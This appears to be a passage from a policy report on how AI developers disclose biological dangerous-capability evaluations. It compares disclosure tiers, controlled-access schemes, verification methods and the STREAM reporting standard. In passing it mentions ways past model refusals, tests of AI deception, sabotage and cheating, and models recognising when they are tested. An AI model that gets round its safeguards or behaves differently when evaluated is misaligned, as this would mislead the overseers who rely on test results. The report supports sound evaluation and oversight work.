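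Proposals for sharing biological data have become more restrictive. In 2004, a committee of the US National Research Council advised against restricting genome data on microbes, even those that could be used for bioterrorism. Its chair told Russo (*NRC wants genome data unfettered*) that science had more to gain from free exchange than from restrictions. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026) instead proposes restricting a narrow set of pathogen data that AI could make easier to misuse. It would leave almost everything else open and have governments review the restrictions regularly.

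### What each part of an evaluation could give away

The risk depends on which part of an evaluation a tester releases:

| Part | What it contains | Main risk if released |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Who might attack, how, and where AI would help them | It could suggest a plan or show an attacker which step to work on |
| Items | The questions or tasks | A question can reveal which problems matter, even without its answer |
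| Answers and grading rules | Solutions that experts have checked | They are more reliable than anything the model wrote |
| Transcripts | Prompts, replies and tool use | They may contain correct hazardous advice and the prompts that produced it |
| Elicitation method | Prompts, tools, scaffold or extra training | Others could use it to get the same performance |
| Scores | How well each model did | They can show an attacker which model to use |
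| Safeguard weaknesses | Ways past the model's refusals | Anyone could use them until the developer fixes them |

Hacking tests often become safer to publish over time, because a software flaw loses most of its usefulness to attackers once users install the fix. Knowledge of how to make a toxin or grow a virus doesn't become safer to share in the same way. Safeguard weaknesses in downloadable models can also remain exploitable after the developer fixes its own copy, because it can't fix the copies other people have already made.

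Published scores can help an attacker choose a model, even though they contain no instructions. Suppose three downloadable models score 24%, 27% and 61% on a test of virology troubleshooting. An attacker with little training couldn't judge which model gives sound advice, but could find out from the scores. This probably helps little when the model that is best at virology is also the best known, since the attacker would have tried it anyway. It helps more when an obscure model is unusually good at virology or has unusually weak safeguards.

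A tester could publish a broad band, such as "below expert level", instead of the exact score. This gives an attacker less information, but other researchers can no longer tell whether two models in the same band differ.

### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) is the AI industry's main attempt to sort these parts by audience. The Forum's member firms develop frontier models, and it drew up the tiers from discussions with experts. They cover biology only:

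| Tier | Usually in this tier | In this tier unless the results are too sensitive, or safe enough to share more widely |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Public | Research question, scientific field, general method, profile of human participants, limitations, and full methods and results for public benchmarks | Models tested, example tasks, analysis method, main findings |
| 2. Trusted networks | Detailed methods | Full threat models, detailed analysis, how testers enhanced the model |
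| 3. Private | Training data, private datasets | Specific weaknesses of a model |

Trusted networks can include government agencies, selected researchers, other AI developers and key vendors. Information in the private tier goes only to those who need it to deal with the risk, such as the model's developer or a national security agency. The Forum allows information about a weakness to be shared more widely once the developer has fixed it, or after a set time such as 12 months.

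A laboratory with its own biology benchmark would publish the model's accuracy, the overall risk level and one example question, with details such as the name of the virus removed. It would not have to publish how it enhanced the model. Many of the experts wanted this made public, but the Forum did not find enough agreement to put it in the first tier. As a compromise, the Forum suggests that developers might publish how many hours they spent enhancing the model or their general approach, such as giving it tools.

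This omission makes scores much harder to compare, and it seems broader than necessary. An attacker would learn almost nothing from a token limit or a number of attempts, but could directly use a prompt that defeats refusals or a set of training examples. Developers could publish the token limits and attempt counts while restricting access to the prompts and training examples.

The Forum gives conflicting advice on when to name a model. It recommends naming a model that is already publicly available, because outside security experts can then help reduce the risk. It also recommends against naming a model if the results show an exploitable weakness that could significantly increase biological risk. A public model can have such a weakness, and the Forum doesn't explain which recommendation then applies.

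Letting the results decide what to publish creates another problem, because readers can learn from what is missing. Suppose 10% of evaluations find a serious danger. Developers withhold the score in 90% of those cases, and in 10% of the others for ordinary reasons such as lack of time. Then

P(danger | score missing) = (0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.10) = 50%

When a score is missing, the chance that the model is dangerous rises from 10% to 50%, so an attacker could treat the gap as a reason to choose that model. Almost all the published scores would be reassuring. A developer can avoid giving this clue by choosing which fields to publish before it runs the test and keeping to that choice whatever the result. It must then either publish some alarming scores or withhold some reassuring ones.

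### Where the Canadian guidance differs

ISED also sorts information by audience, but its guidance covers every kind of evaluation. The public should get enough to understand a result without getting help to misuse a model. Trusted actors, such as governments, designated evaluation networks and independent oversight bodies, may get more sensitive information under suitable controls. Developers may need everything, including details of vulnerabilities, to improve their models.

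ISED and the Forum differ mainly in their defaults. ISED wants evaluators to be as transparent as possible and to decide deliberately what to withhold. The Forum wants information shared more widely only when there is high confidence that sharing it will cause no hazard. A tester who isn't sure whether a transcript is dangerous would therefore have to withhold it under the Forum's rule, but would have to justify withholding it under ISED's.

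They also differ on several details:

| Question | Frontier Model Forum | ISED |
|---|---|---|
| Must the report name the model? | Not if the results could significantly increase biological risk | Yes, with its version and settings |
| Who may learn of a specific way past the safeguards? | Those who need it for a decision about the risk | The developer, and trusted bodies such as other government institutes |
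| Are rival developers trusted recipients? | Yes, they can be | It gives only public and independent bodies as examples |
| Must testers declare conflicts of interest? | Not listed | Yes |

The second row could matter if the British institute found a way past Model X's refusals. ISED's approach would let that institute send the method securely to its Canadian counterpart, which could check whether other models had the same weakness. The Forum's private tier would require the Canadian institute to show that the method affected a decision it had to make.

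When test items must stay secret, ISED recommends describing how the designers made and validated them, and including enough metadata for others to assess the result and possibly some synthetic examples. STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, also has rules for omitted details.

### A restricted result that is still FAIR

The FAIR principles allow restricted access, and geneticists already publish data this way. The data behind *Genetic variants in recurrent euploid pregnancy loss*, a study of miscarriage, are in dbGaP, a database run by the US National Institutes of Health. Anyone can look up their versioned identifier, phs003971.v1.p1. The article contains the summary findings and explains how to apply for the genomes.

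Lab A could describe its virology result in the same way. In the invented record below, "restricted" means approved applicants can see the information, and "absent" means no applicant can get it through the repository.

| Field | Entry | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers | Permanent codes for the result and for Virology test v2 | Public |
| Model | Model X, snapshot of 1 May 2026, safeguards off | Public |
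| Provenance | Lab A developed the model and ran the test; no outside reviewer | Public |
| Score | 42%, with a 95% interval of 32% to 52%; virologists averaged 55% | Public |
| Settings | One attempt, no web search, temperature 1.0, exact harness version | Public |
| Elicitation effort | 60 hours of work on prompts; no extra training | Public |
| Exact prompts | The text Lab A used | Restricted |
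| Item description | 100 written-answer questions on laboratory troubleshooting | Public |
| How the items were made | Six virologists wrote them; three others answered them without the key | Public |
| Synthetic examples | Three questions about a harmless virus | Public |
| Items and answer key | The full file | Restricted |
| Result for each item | Right or wrong, under a code number | Public |
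| Model's answers | The full text | Restricted |
| Threat model | A short summary | Public |
| Full threat model | The detailed account | Restricted |
| Ways past the safeguards | A note that Lab A sent them to a government institute | Absent |
| Access | Who may apply, how, who decides and how long it takes | Public |
| Licence and review date | Terms of reuse, and the date Lab A will reconsider the restrictions | Public |

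Outsiders can learn a lot from the coded results at little risk. If Lab B ran the same items on Model Y and used the same codes, anyone could calculate the paired standard error of the difference without reading the questions. To support this, *Every Eval Ever* would have to make the text of each item optional.

A similar scheme already exists for one piece of AI safety research. In a study published in *Science*, a team that included Microsoft researchers used AI protein-design tools to redesign proteins of concern, such as the toxin ricin, on a computer. Some of the redesigned versions got past the screening software that DNA manufacturers use to catch dangerous orders. The team worked confidentially with manufacturers and biosecurity organisations on fixes, and published only after the fixes were in wide use.

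Microsoft Research's *When AI Meets Biology* (2025) describes how outsiders can get the sensitive data and methods. They apply to IBBIS, a biosecurity non-profit, with their identity, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of experts reviews each request. IBBIS sorts the material into tiers by hazard, from summaries to working software, and successful applicants sign terms of use that include non-disclosure. The arrangement has rules for releasing material when the risk falls and for naming a successor if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for it indefinitely. Most evaluators do not plan that far ahead, although they need continued funding to keep answering requests.

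### How controlled access works for genomes

Genome repositories have much more experience of deciding who may see restricted data. UK Biobank, for example, is a charity that holds health and genetic data on 500,000 volunteers. It requires a research institution to have a record of legitimate health research and to operate from a country that isn't under British, American or EU sanctions (UK Biobank, 2026). Each researcher must have a link to a recognised organisation and pass a background check. The application must explain the research, how it serves the public interest and which data it needs. The institution then signs a non-negotiable contract.

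Other repositories use committees whose procedures vary widely. *Achieving Procedural Parity in Managing Access to Genomic and Related Health Data* found that 11% of committees let a single member process requests, while 37% involve the full committee. Some 41% require unanimity and another 41% a majority vote. An applicant could therefore succeed with one committee and fail with another, even if their members held the same views. The work was not in the job description of 71% of the members.

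Applicants pay moderate fees. A three-year project costs £3,000 for UK Biobank's basic data, £6,000 with laboratory measurements and £9,000 with imaging and whole genomes. Students and researchers in lower-income countries pay £500, according to UK Biobank's price list. The wait may be a greater burden. The dbGaP committee for the miscarriage study typically replies within several weeks, but *Practical Barriers and Ethical Challenges in Genetic Data Sharing*, an older survey, found that a quarter of 80 first-time dbGaP users did not report having their data within four months.

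A four-month wait would be too long for an outsider who wants to check a dangerous-capability result before a developer releases the model. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) raises the same concern about restrictions on pathogen data. A repository of evaluation results would need to handle urgent requests faster, perhaps by approving some reviewers in advance.

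Choosing applicants also needs care, because UK Biobank's rules suit universities, while an AI evaluator may be a small non-profit with few publications. In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, NTI argues for balancing security with fair access and recommends stricter controls for riskier tools. Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026), in *Know Your Scientist*, propose three levels of identity checks for users of biological AI tools, modelled on banks' anti-money-laundering rules. They prefer checking people to filtering content because software can't yet reliably predict what a new biological design will do.

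### How controlled access failed

In April 2026, someone emailed UK Biobank anonymously to warn that its data were for sale on Xianyu, a Chinese online marketplace. UK Biobank found two more listings and traced all three to hospitals with approved projects. In one case, a postgraduate researcher not registered on the project had used a colleague's login to export data. In another, a temporary employee had gained access through a registered researcher's account. The marketplace's owner removed the listings, and UK Biobank believes nobody bought the data.

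UK Biobank had moved most research to an online platform in 2024 and blocked direct downloads of participants' data. But researchers could still download their own results, and nobody checked whether those files contained data about individuals. UK Biobank's monitoring did not detect the listings. UK Biobank also relied heavily on promises from institutions, which formally declare every year that they are following the contract. Yet about 700 had failed to confirm that they had deleted old downloads.

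Some researchers had already exposed participants' data by accident, posting it along with the analysis code that journals often require them to publish. The Next Web's *UK Biobank’s 500,000 genomes were listed for sale on Alibaba* reports that an investigation in March had found dozens of such leaks on GitHub. Evaluation logs could easily leak the same way, because testers often keep transcripts in the same folders as their code.

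The breach also cut off honest users. UK Biobank closed the platform on 23 April and emailed 28,582 researchers, saying it expected to reopen in early May. In late October, UK Biobank was still waiting for approval from the British government and health data authorities, according to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026). The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) invites researchers to hear about a staged reopening.

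UK Biobank follows the Five Safes, a widely used framework for sensitive data. Progress Educational Trust's *UK Biobank accepts data security recommendations* (2026) reports that the government's new guidance on genomic data uses it as well. It could also work for a virology test:

| Principle | UK Biobank's approach | For the virology test |
|---|---|---|
| Safe data | Remove names and other identifying details | Remove hazardous details that the score doesn't depend on |
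| Safe projects | Approve health research in the public interest | Approve a stated purpose, such as checking the answer key |
| Safe people | Vet researchers and institutions | Vet reviewers for both expertise and security |
| Safe settings | Set security terms by contract and, since 2024, keep most analysis on the platform | Use a supervised room or an offline computer |
| Safe outputs | Review publications; check every download before the platform reopens | Have a second person check notes and results before they leave |

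Checking every download by hand would take UK Biobank more than 80 full-time staff, or roughly one for every 360 researchers. An evaluation repository with 50 approved reviewers might manage with one part-time checker. However, a virology test is much harder to contain than a database of half a million people, because a reviewer could photograph 100 questions or remember the most dangerous ones, and download checks would catch neither.

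An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre said UK Biobank's most important change was ending downloads, because the old system depended on trust. For the most hazardous items, a repository could go further and let researchers submit an analysis without seeing the data. Staff would run it on the restricted answers and return only the results.

### Checking a result without publishing the test

A trusted body can run the test itself. ISED considers impartial third parties, including the government institutes in the International Network, well suited to holding private test sets. NIST's blind tests already work this way for image analysis. A rerun gives outsiders a second score from a tester with less reason than the developer to want a low one. The body would need secure computers, staff who can judge the answers, and a version of the model with its safeguards off. It would also have to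 send hazardous test items to the developer's servers unless the developer handed over the weights.

Expert attestation costs less. The laboratory lets an independent specialist read the restricted material, and the specialist publishes a signed opinion on it. To be useful, the statement should cover:

- which items, prompts and transcripts the specialist read, and who chose them
- whether the specialist could run new tests
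- any disagreement with the laboratory's conclusions or with its reasons for withholding material
- who paid, and whether the laboratory could edit or block the statement

Without these details, an attestation could be based on anything from a week of reading the transcripts to an afternoon slide presentation. UK Biobank's yearly declarations show the weakness of the least demanding kind of attestation, in which institutions vouch for themselves and nobody checks their claims.

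Cryptography can prevent a laboratory from changing its test after seeing the results. Before testing Model X, Lab A would add a long random string to each of the 100 items and publish a checksum for each one. The strings stop outsiders from checking a guessed question against the published checksums. After the test, a reviewer would pick 20 code numbers at random, and Lab A would show the reviewer those items with their strings. The reviewer would recalculate the checksums, and a mismatch would reveal a changed item.

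It matters that the reviewer chooses the 20 items. If 10 of the 100 items had serious faults, a random sample of 20 would include at least one of them about 90% of the time, whereas a sample chosen by Lab A might include none.

Secure enclaves could protect both sides' secrets during the test. An enclave is a protected part of a computer where a program can run while the machine's owner cannot read its memory. The evaluator would send encrypted test items, the developer would send encrypted weights, and both would inspect the harness beforehand. The enclave would run the test and release only the score, with a signed record of which program ran. Both sides would have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and running a frontier model across many protected chips is harder than running it on one.

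Other methods compute directly on encrypted data or prove mathematically that a particular model gave a particular answer. They require less trust in hardware but add so much computation that they are hard to use on large models.

Releasing only a score would also hide the faults that people find by reading logs. An enclave would have certified Pythia's score of zero as genuine, even though a software fault caused it. The two sides could reduce this problem by letting an approved reviewer read the transcripts inside the protected system. Testers also improve prompts by reading a model's failed attempts, so a score-only test is a poor way to measure the most a model can do.

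### Whether secrecy protects weak tests

Critics of restricted evaluations can point out that a laboratory that hides its items, prompts and transcripts can run a poor test and report a reassuring score, perhaps without intending to mislead anyone. Bad prompts can make a model look safer than it is, and the people who wrote them might not notice. Defenders reply that qualified reviewers with full access can catch such mistakes, even if the material is kept from the public.

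The joint tests by the American, British and Singaporean institutes support the defenders of confidential sharing, since the institutes found the cause of Singapore's low maths score without the public's help. The case of the redesigned toxins is also encouraging, because a small confidential group found a serious weakness and got it fixed.

SWE-bench Verified supports the critics, because users of the public test found a way for agents to cheat even after it had passed an expert review. A few reviewers, however skilled, will probably miss some problems that thousands of users would find. None of these cases shows how often laboratories hide weak tests of hazardous abilities, because there is no public record of faults that no outsider has seen.

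UK Biobank's response to its breach raises the question of who chooses the reviewers. The chair of its own audit and risk committee led the review. UK Biobank also hired an independent risk expert and published criticisms of its own conduct, but the campaign group medConfidential, in *Biobank’s assurances get broken yet again*, called the report "neither comprehensive nor forensic". Critics would have found a stricter review easier to accept, even if it had reached the same conclusions.

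Laboratories could be most open about results used to claim that a model cannot do something dangerous. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some experts want more transparency when developers make such claims. These results most need checking because a poor test is most misleading here. They are also usually the safest to disclose, since prompts that failed to get useful answers give an attacker little to copy. The test items and answer key would still have to stay restricted, because they are dangerous whether or not the model could solve them.

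Model X scored below the virologists, so Lab A could publish most of its prompts and a sample of wrong answers after checking them for hazardous details. In the record above, Lab A restricts both and lists no outside reviewer. Readers know that Lab A spent 60 hours on prompts, but they have to trust Lab A about the prompts' quality.

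## Reporting standards, and how closely developers' reports follow them

Readers would have to take less on trust if developers agreed on which details a report must include. One standard for this, STREAM (A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports), deals specifically with dangerous-capability results.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 criteria for reporting a model's results on chemical and biological benchmarks. Most of its eight authors work at METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio, the research institute GovAI or Stanford University. They started from a checklist that one of them, Luca Righetti, had written for earlier test reports. The three lead authors developed it separately, merged their drafts, and revised the result after comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies.

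### What a STREAM report contains

| Category | Criteria | What the report must cover |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The danger the test is meant to inform, the scores that would rule it in or out, and a sample item with an answer |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | The number and format of items, how the designers made and checked the answer key, and who or what graded the answers |
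| Model elicitation | 3 | Exact model versions, active safeguards, and the prompts, tools and limits |
| Model performance | 3 | Scores, their uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | How people did on the test, or why there is no human comparison and what replaces it |
| Results interpretation | 5 | The conclusion about risk, what would have changed it, a forecast, the time available for review before release, and any disagreements |

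No evaluation has to meet all 28 criteria. Three apply only if people grade the answers and three only if a model does, so neither set applies to a multiple-choice test. Another three apply only if the report compares the model with people, and two only if it doesn't. A test with a judge model and a human comparison has 23 criteria to meet, and a multiple-choice test with a human comparison has 20.

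Each criterion has a minimum and some further details for full credit. A report earns half a point for the whole minimum, and a full point if it also gives all or most of the further details. Otherwise it earns nothing, because extra details can't make up for a missing part of the minimum. Here is how Lab A's public record from the previous section would do on six of the criteria:

| Criterion | Minimum | Added for full credit | Lab A |
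|---|---|---|---|
| Number of items | How many the model answered | How the tester chose them, if the test has more | 1: all 100 |
| Uncertainty | An interval or standard error | The number of runs | 1: a 95% interval from one attempt |
| Safeguards | Which were active, and whether testers tried to get past them | How hard they tried, and how often the model refused | 0.5: safeguards off, but nothing about refusals |
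| Elicitation | How the tester prompted the model, with which tools and scaffold | Sample prompts, how staff developed them, token limits and temperature | 0: no description of the prompts |
| Human sample | How many people took the test, and their qualifications | How the tester recruited them | 0: "virologists", but not how many |
| Example item | One real item with an answer, redacted if necessary | Whether the item is typical | 0: only synthetic questions, without answers |

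Lab A's record is much fuller than most in the public registries, but it scores only 2.5 points out of 6. Most of the gaps would take a sentence or two to fill. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers for every criterion and found that many needed only a sentence or two.

McCaslin and colleagues consider a report insufficient for independent scrutiny unless it earns full credit on every applicable criterion in the standard. They kept the half points to recognise honest but incomplete efforts.

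Some of the criteria cover things that a registry record normally leaves out. For example, the developer must report how long the safety team had to consider the results before release. Stating only that the team had some time earns half a point, and giving the number of days earns a full point. The developer must also report any notable disagreement among staff about what the results meant. If readers learned that three of eight team members wanted a higher risk rating, they would look at the evidence more carefully, even if the score was reassuring.

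In other respects STREAM requires less than a good registry record. It has no criterion for item-level data, and a tester who used an open-source agent framework need only name it. Naming the software does not ensure that a rerun repeats the same test. In the HELM reruns, an update to one supporting library had changed which items the models received.

STREAM also gives credit only for what appears in the model report itself. If a benchmark's paper reports human scores, a developer must repeat them to get credit. Under the FAIR principles, a permanent link to the paper would be enough. Repeating information saves readers from searching several documents, but copying can introduce errors, such as quoting human scores from a different version of the test.

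McCaslin and colleagues provide a three-page template to make this reporting easier. Developers fill in one part once for all their tests, with details such as the threat models and the usual prompts and limits, and another part for each test. Much of the template consists of sentences with blanks or alternatives, such as "was / was not identical" for whether the tested version matched the public one. A program could read answers like these almost as easily as the fields of a registry.

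### Leaving out sensitive details

A developer can omit a detail without losing credit if publishing it would create a security risk or reveal a proprietary method. It must instead share the detail with an independent third party, such as a government institute, and confirm in the report that it has done so. The third party must also provide a statement about what it saw. For a sample question, the developer can simply black out the dangerous parts, such as the name of the pathogen, as long as readers can still see how difficult the task is.

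This rule is stricter than the Frontier Model Forum's tiers, which let a developer restrict its elicitation methods without anyone vouching for them. Lab A restricted its prompts and had no outside reviewer, so it would get no credit for the prompts under STREAM.

The rule works only if suitable third parties exist and developers cooperate with them. If OpenAI and Anthropic stop giving their new models to the UK's AI Security Institute, as news reports suggested in September 2026, they will need someone else to attest to the details they leave out of their reports.

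### How three reports from 2025 compared

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) scores the model reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM. The companies published these reports between April and June 2025, before STREAM existed, so the scores describe normal practice at the time.

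For most tests, two of the three researchers graded the report separately and wrote down their reasons. All three then met to settle disagreements, by majority vote in a few cases. Because they lacked time, only one researcher made the first assessment of the Gemini report. The researchers sent the results to each company's safety team and considered objections before finalising the grades.

These are the numbers of criteria that each report met at least partly:

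| Model report | Evaluation | Criteria met | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | ProtocolQA, on laboratory protocols | 11 of 20 | 55% |
| o3 | Long-form biorisk questions | 8 of 22 | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Its best-documented evaluation | 11 of 23 | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its best-documented evaluations | 5 of 19 | 26% |

The totals for o3 and Opus 4 may be swapped. Under STREAM's rules, 23 criteria should apply to OpenAI's ProtocolQA, which used written answers, and 20 to a multiple-choice test like those Anthropic probably used. Correcting this would put o3 at 48% and Opus 4 at 55%, so it is unclear from the table whether OpenAI or Anthropic reported more fully. The gap between both of them and Google is much larger.

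Reed and colleagues also took the best grade that any of the three reports earned on each of the 23 criteria. That grade was "fully met" for eight criteria and "partly met" for another eight. Companies could improve a good deal by copying one another, but a report that matched the best grade on every criterion would still score only 12 out of 23, counting each partly met criterion as half a point.

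Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, in which models troubleshoot laboratory experiments. Only Google gave confidence intervals, but it omitted human scores, which the other two reported. A reader needs both to judge whether a model has outperformed human experts.

No report met the remaining seven criteria. Three of them stand out:

- **Sample questions.** Anthropic reported results on a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons without showing any of them. Readers couldn't tell whether the questions asked for facts or for plans. With so few questions, a score of 50% would also have a margin of error of about 17 points either way.
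- **Full details of elicitation.** The reports gave some basic information, but not enough for a reader to judge whether better prompts or more computation would have raised the scores.
- **What would have changed the conclusion.** Anthropic published a threshold for each benchmark, and OpenAI had indicative thresholds internally. Neither explained which combination of results would have led it to rate the model as more dangerous.

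### What the missing details hid

Some omissions changed what a reader would conclude. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which showed that it had improved. Reed and colleagues added published scores from human experts and found that Gemini beat them on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The comparison with experts is much more informative about the danger, although the virology result favors Gemini because the experts had taken a harder version in which they had to find every correct option, while Gemini had to pick only one.

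The same difference in format affected OpenAI's results. Its report used the single-answer version of the virology test, on which o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio, which designed the test, later ran both models on the harder version:

| Version of the virology test | o1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Choose one answer | 59% | 59% |
| Find every correct answer | 35% | 44% |

Someone who saw only the first row would conclude that o3 was no better at troubleshooting virology than its predecessor. OpenAI named the format it used, and SecureBio published its recommended version only after the o3 report came out. But OpenAI didn't explain that the easier format might hide an improvement. It was much clearer about ProtocolQA, which it had changed from multiple choice to written answers.

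The comparison has several weaknesses. All three researchers helped to write STREAM, so they were scoring other people's reports by their own rules, and they accept that reasonable people could disagree with some of the scores. Counting criteria also treats every omission as equally serious, although leaving out the elicitation method matters more than leaving out how the graders were recruited. The three reports were also among the most detailed of the period. Some other companies had published no report for their main models, or too little about biology to be worth scoring, so the industry average was probably lower.

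The results are also old. All three companies have since released several generations of models, and nobody appears to have published STREAM scores for reports from 2026. STREAM still seems to be in its first version, although McCaslin and colleagues thought it would be relatively straightforward to extend to hacking or AI self-improvement.

### Official guidance

Governments have been writing their own guidance on how to run and report evaluations:

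| Document | Status | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 | Draft of January 2026 | Automated benchmark tests of language models and agents |
| The International Network's best-practice document | Published in July 2026 | Automated tests that evaluators take from others and run themselves |
| NIST SP 2400-801 | Draft of November 2026 | Studies of how much AI helps people do a task |

NIST invited comments on its draft *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* until the end of March. The draft covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. It is voluntary and written mainly for technical staff at organisations that evaluate AI. It still appears to be a draft, and the International Network's document cited it as one in July.

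NIST described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge" and asked commenters which practices in the draft were already established and which were still developing. It also acknowledged that automated benchmarks can't meet every objective, and plans voluntary guidelines for other kinds of evaluation.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wrote its document for independent evaluators, who often have little money. These evaluators should first decide why they are running a test, then define what it is meant to measure, and then justify the claim that it does. Finding out whether a model could help criminals hack a bank requires a different test from ranking models by programming skill.

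The Network also warns that if software has to do the grading, evaluators may drift towards testing abilities that software can grade easily and away from those they care about. On a virology test, this could mean asking for the name of a reagent when evaluators want to know whether the model can rescue a failed experiment. The Network therefore advises evaluators to justify any decision to automate grading.

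Much of what safety researchers test falls outside the document:

| Left out | Example from earlier sections |
|---|---|
| Agents | Hacking tasks such as Cybench |
| How models tend to behave | Tests of deception, sabotage and cheating |
| Safeguards | Attempts to get a model to answer forbidden requests |
| Human uplift | Whether a model helps a novice in a laboratory |
| Building new tests | Writing the questions for Virology test v2 |
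| Interpreting results | Deciding whether 42% is dangerous |

The Network notes that many of its practices also apply to agents and refers readers to other documents for the rest. STREAM goes further in the last row of the table, with five criteria on how a developer reached its conclusion about risk.

The Network's members agree on some principles of reporting. Their *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, which followed a 2025 meeting in San Diego, recommends that evaluators describe each evaluation separately, explain their choices, and write the main findings so that policymakers can understand them. The members consider report templates an effective way to do this. But the people at the meeting, who included researchers and companies, could not agree on how flexible a template should be or how much evaluators should reveal about concerning capabilities.

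### Uplift studies

An uplift study measures how much an AI model helps people with a task by comparing their performance with and without the model. This gauges the real danger more directly than asking the model questions, because a model may answer correctly and still fail to help a novice complete the task.

The results can be hard to interpret. Suppose that 12 of 40 novices complete a laboratory task with Model X's help, and 6 of another 40 complete it using only web searches. The success rate is 30% with the model and 15% without it, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 3 points worse to 33 points better, so the model may have made no difference.

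McCaslin and colleagues left uplift studies out of STREAM's criteria but interviewed people who had run them. Researchers can't ask novices to make a real pathogen, so they use a harmless substitute that may be easier or harder to produce. They can study one step closely or the whole process roughly. They may have only a few days for a study before a release, while a real attacker could spend months learning with the model. No design solves all of these problems, so McCaslin and colleagues recommend that researchers disclose how they chose and designed the task, why they picked their measures, and whether experts advised them. Evaluators could adapt reporting standards from medicine, including SPIRIT for trial plans and CONSORT for trial results.

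On 24 November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a draft guide to studies of uplift from super intelligence (SI), with comments open until 22 February. NIST (2026) also uses the term "SI" in a new draft on attacks against AI systems.

### Preregistration and other proposals

A developer who decides what a score means after seeing it can usually find a reassuring interpretation. Model X scored 42% and the virologists averaged 55%. Suppose biology undergraduates averaged 30%. Lab A could say that the model does worse than experts, or that it does better than the kind of novice it might help. Both statements would be true, but they would suggest different decisions about release.

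Preregistration removes this freedom by having researchers record their methods and objectives before they collect data. For AI evaluations, the International Network considers it best practice to design, review and approve the experiments and a draft of the report before anyone connects the model. Lab A would have to say in advance which comparison it would use.

STREAM includes preregistration in two places. For each test, developers must report whether they chose the thresholds before or after the run. For the overall conclusion, they must report what evidence would have changed it and whether they had told the public or a credible third party this beforehand. In an example by McCaslin and colleagues, an imaginary developer gives the British and American institutes a list of five warning signs and promises to raise the model's risk rating if at least three appear. One sign is that the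 model increases novices' success rate by at least 30 percentage points.

The developer may still change its mind when something unexpected comes up, but it should say so. Reed and colleagues suggest an even looser version for companies that prefer to weigh all the evidence together. These companies would publish examples of results that would worry them, without promising to act automatically on such results.

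McCaslin and colleagues also review several related proposals, which overlap with STREAM but have different emphases:

| Proposal | What it emphasises |
|---|---|
| Audit Cards | The circumstances of the evaluation, such as the evaluators' access to data and computing power, and any independent review |
| Foundation Model Transparency Reports | Results from both inside and outside the company, with the prompts, training methods and code behind them |
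| A checklist for rigorous capability evaluations, from researchers at RAND and elsewhere | How to run the evaluation, including preregistered analysis, a stated computing budget and comparison scores |
| Agentic Benchmark Checklist | The known limitations of an agent benchmark, what its designers did about them, and how to interpret the results |

Audit Cards fill the most important gap for outside evaluators by covering how much time and access they had. A low score for Model X would mean much less if an institute had two days and could not turn off the model's safeguards than if it had two months of full access. STREAM covers the time available for considering the results, but has no separate criterion for how long an outside tester had with the model.

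### Whether it is too early to standardise

One argument for waiting is that a standard written today could soon be out of date. STREAM already shows some signs of this. None of its 28 criteria covers whether the model recognised that it was being tested, although the International Network now advises evaluators to report when a model says it is being tested. STREAM mentions token limits only among the details needed for full credit on elicitation, even though they can determine whether an agent crosses a safety threshold.

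McCaslin and colleagues expected this problem and called their standard "version 1" so that they could revise it. However, reports graded under different versions would not be fully comparable. Leaving a core of criteria unchanged and adding new ones separately could keep them partly comparable.

A more serious objection is that a developer can satisfy a checklist without doing good work. STREAM has some protection against this, because its authors replaced vague questions with specific ones, such as whether anyone independent reviewed the answer key. But it deliberately grades the reporting and not the evaluation, so a developer can often earn full credit by explaining why it didn't do something:

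| Criterion | Full credit without doing the work |
|---|---|
| Checking the judge model against people | A brief explanation of why the developer didn't check it |
| Testing under other conditions | A statement that the developer didn't, with a reason |
| Human comparison | A reason for leaving it out, and another reference point |
| Preregistration | A plain statement that there was none, with an account of what would have changed the conclusion |

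A company could therefore run a weak test with an unchecked judge and still get a perfect score. McCaslin and colleagues warn against treating the score as a measure of safety, and anyone who did so would be misled. People who read the report would have less of a problem, because they would learn that nobody had checked the judge. Most model reports from 2025 did not make clear whether anyone had.

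Readers also can't detect some omissions. Several criteria apply only "where applicable", such as the one that asks a report to mention problems during the human tests. If a report mentions none, outsiders can't tell whether there were none or the developer left them out. A standard can't fix this unless someone who has seen the underlying records checks the report.

The number of reporting formats is also growing. Besides the two drafts on benchmarks and uplift, NIST has drafted templates for documenting models and datasets, and in 2026 it collected comments on another evaluation framework, TEVV-Athlon. Laws also require reports. IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use* offers a single format for reporting the risks of models that companies use internally, designed to satisfy rules in California, New York and the EU at once.

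Following even one standard can take a lot of work. A developer with ten biology tests, each using a judge model and a human comparison, would have to address 18 criteria for each test and 5 for the report as a whole, or 185 in all. The template reduces this work because the developer can describe its usual settings once. But if three organisations asked for similar information in slightly different words, the safety team would spend time rewriting answers instead of testing.

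A developer could publish one detailed report and use a language model to extract the answers for STREAM, a registry and a regulator's form. People would still have to check the answers, since a model can misread a table or attach a setting to the wrong test. Extraction also can't recover what the developer never wrote down, so it would have left the same seven criteria blank for the three 2025 reports.

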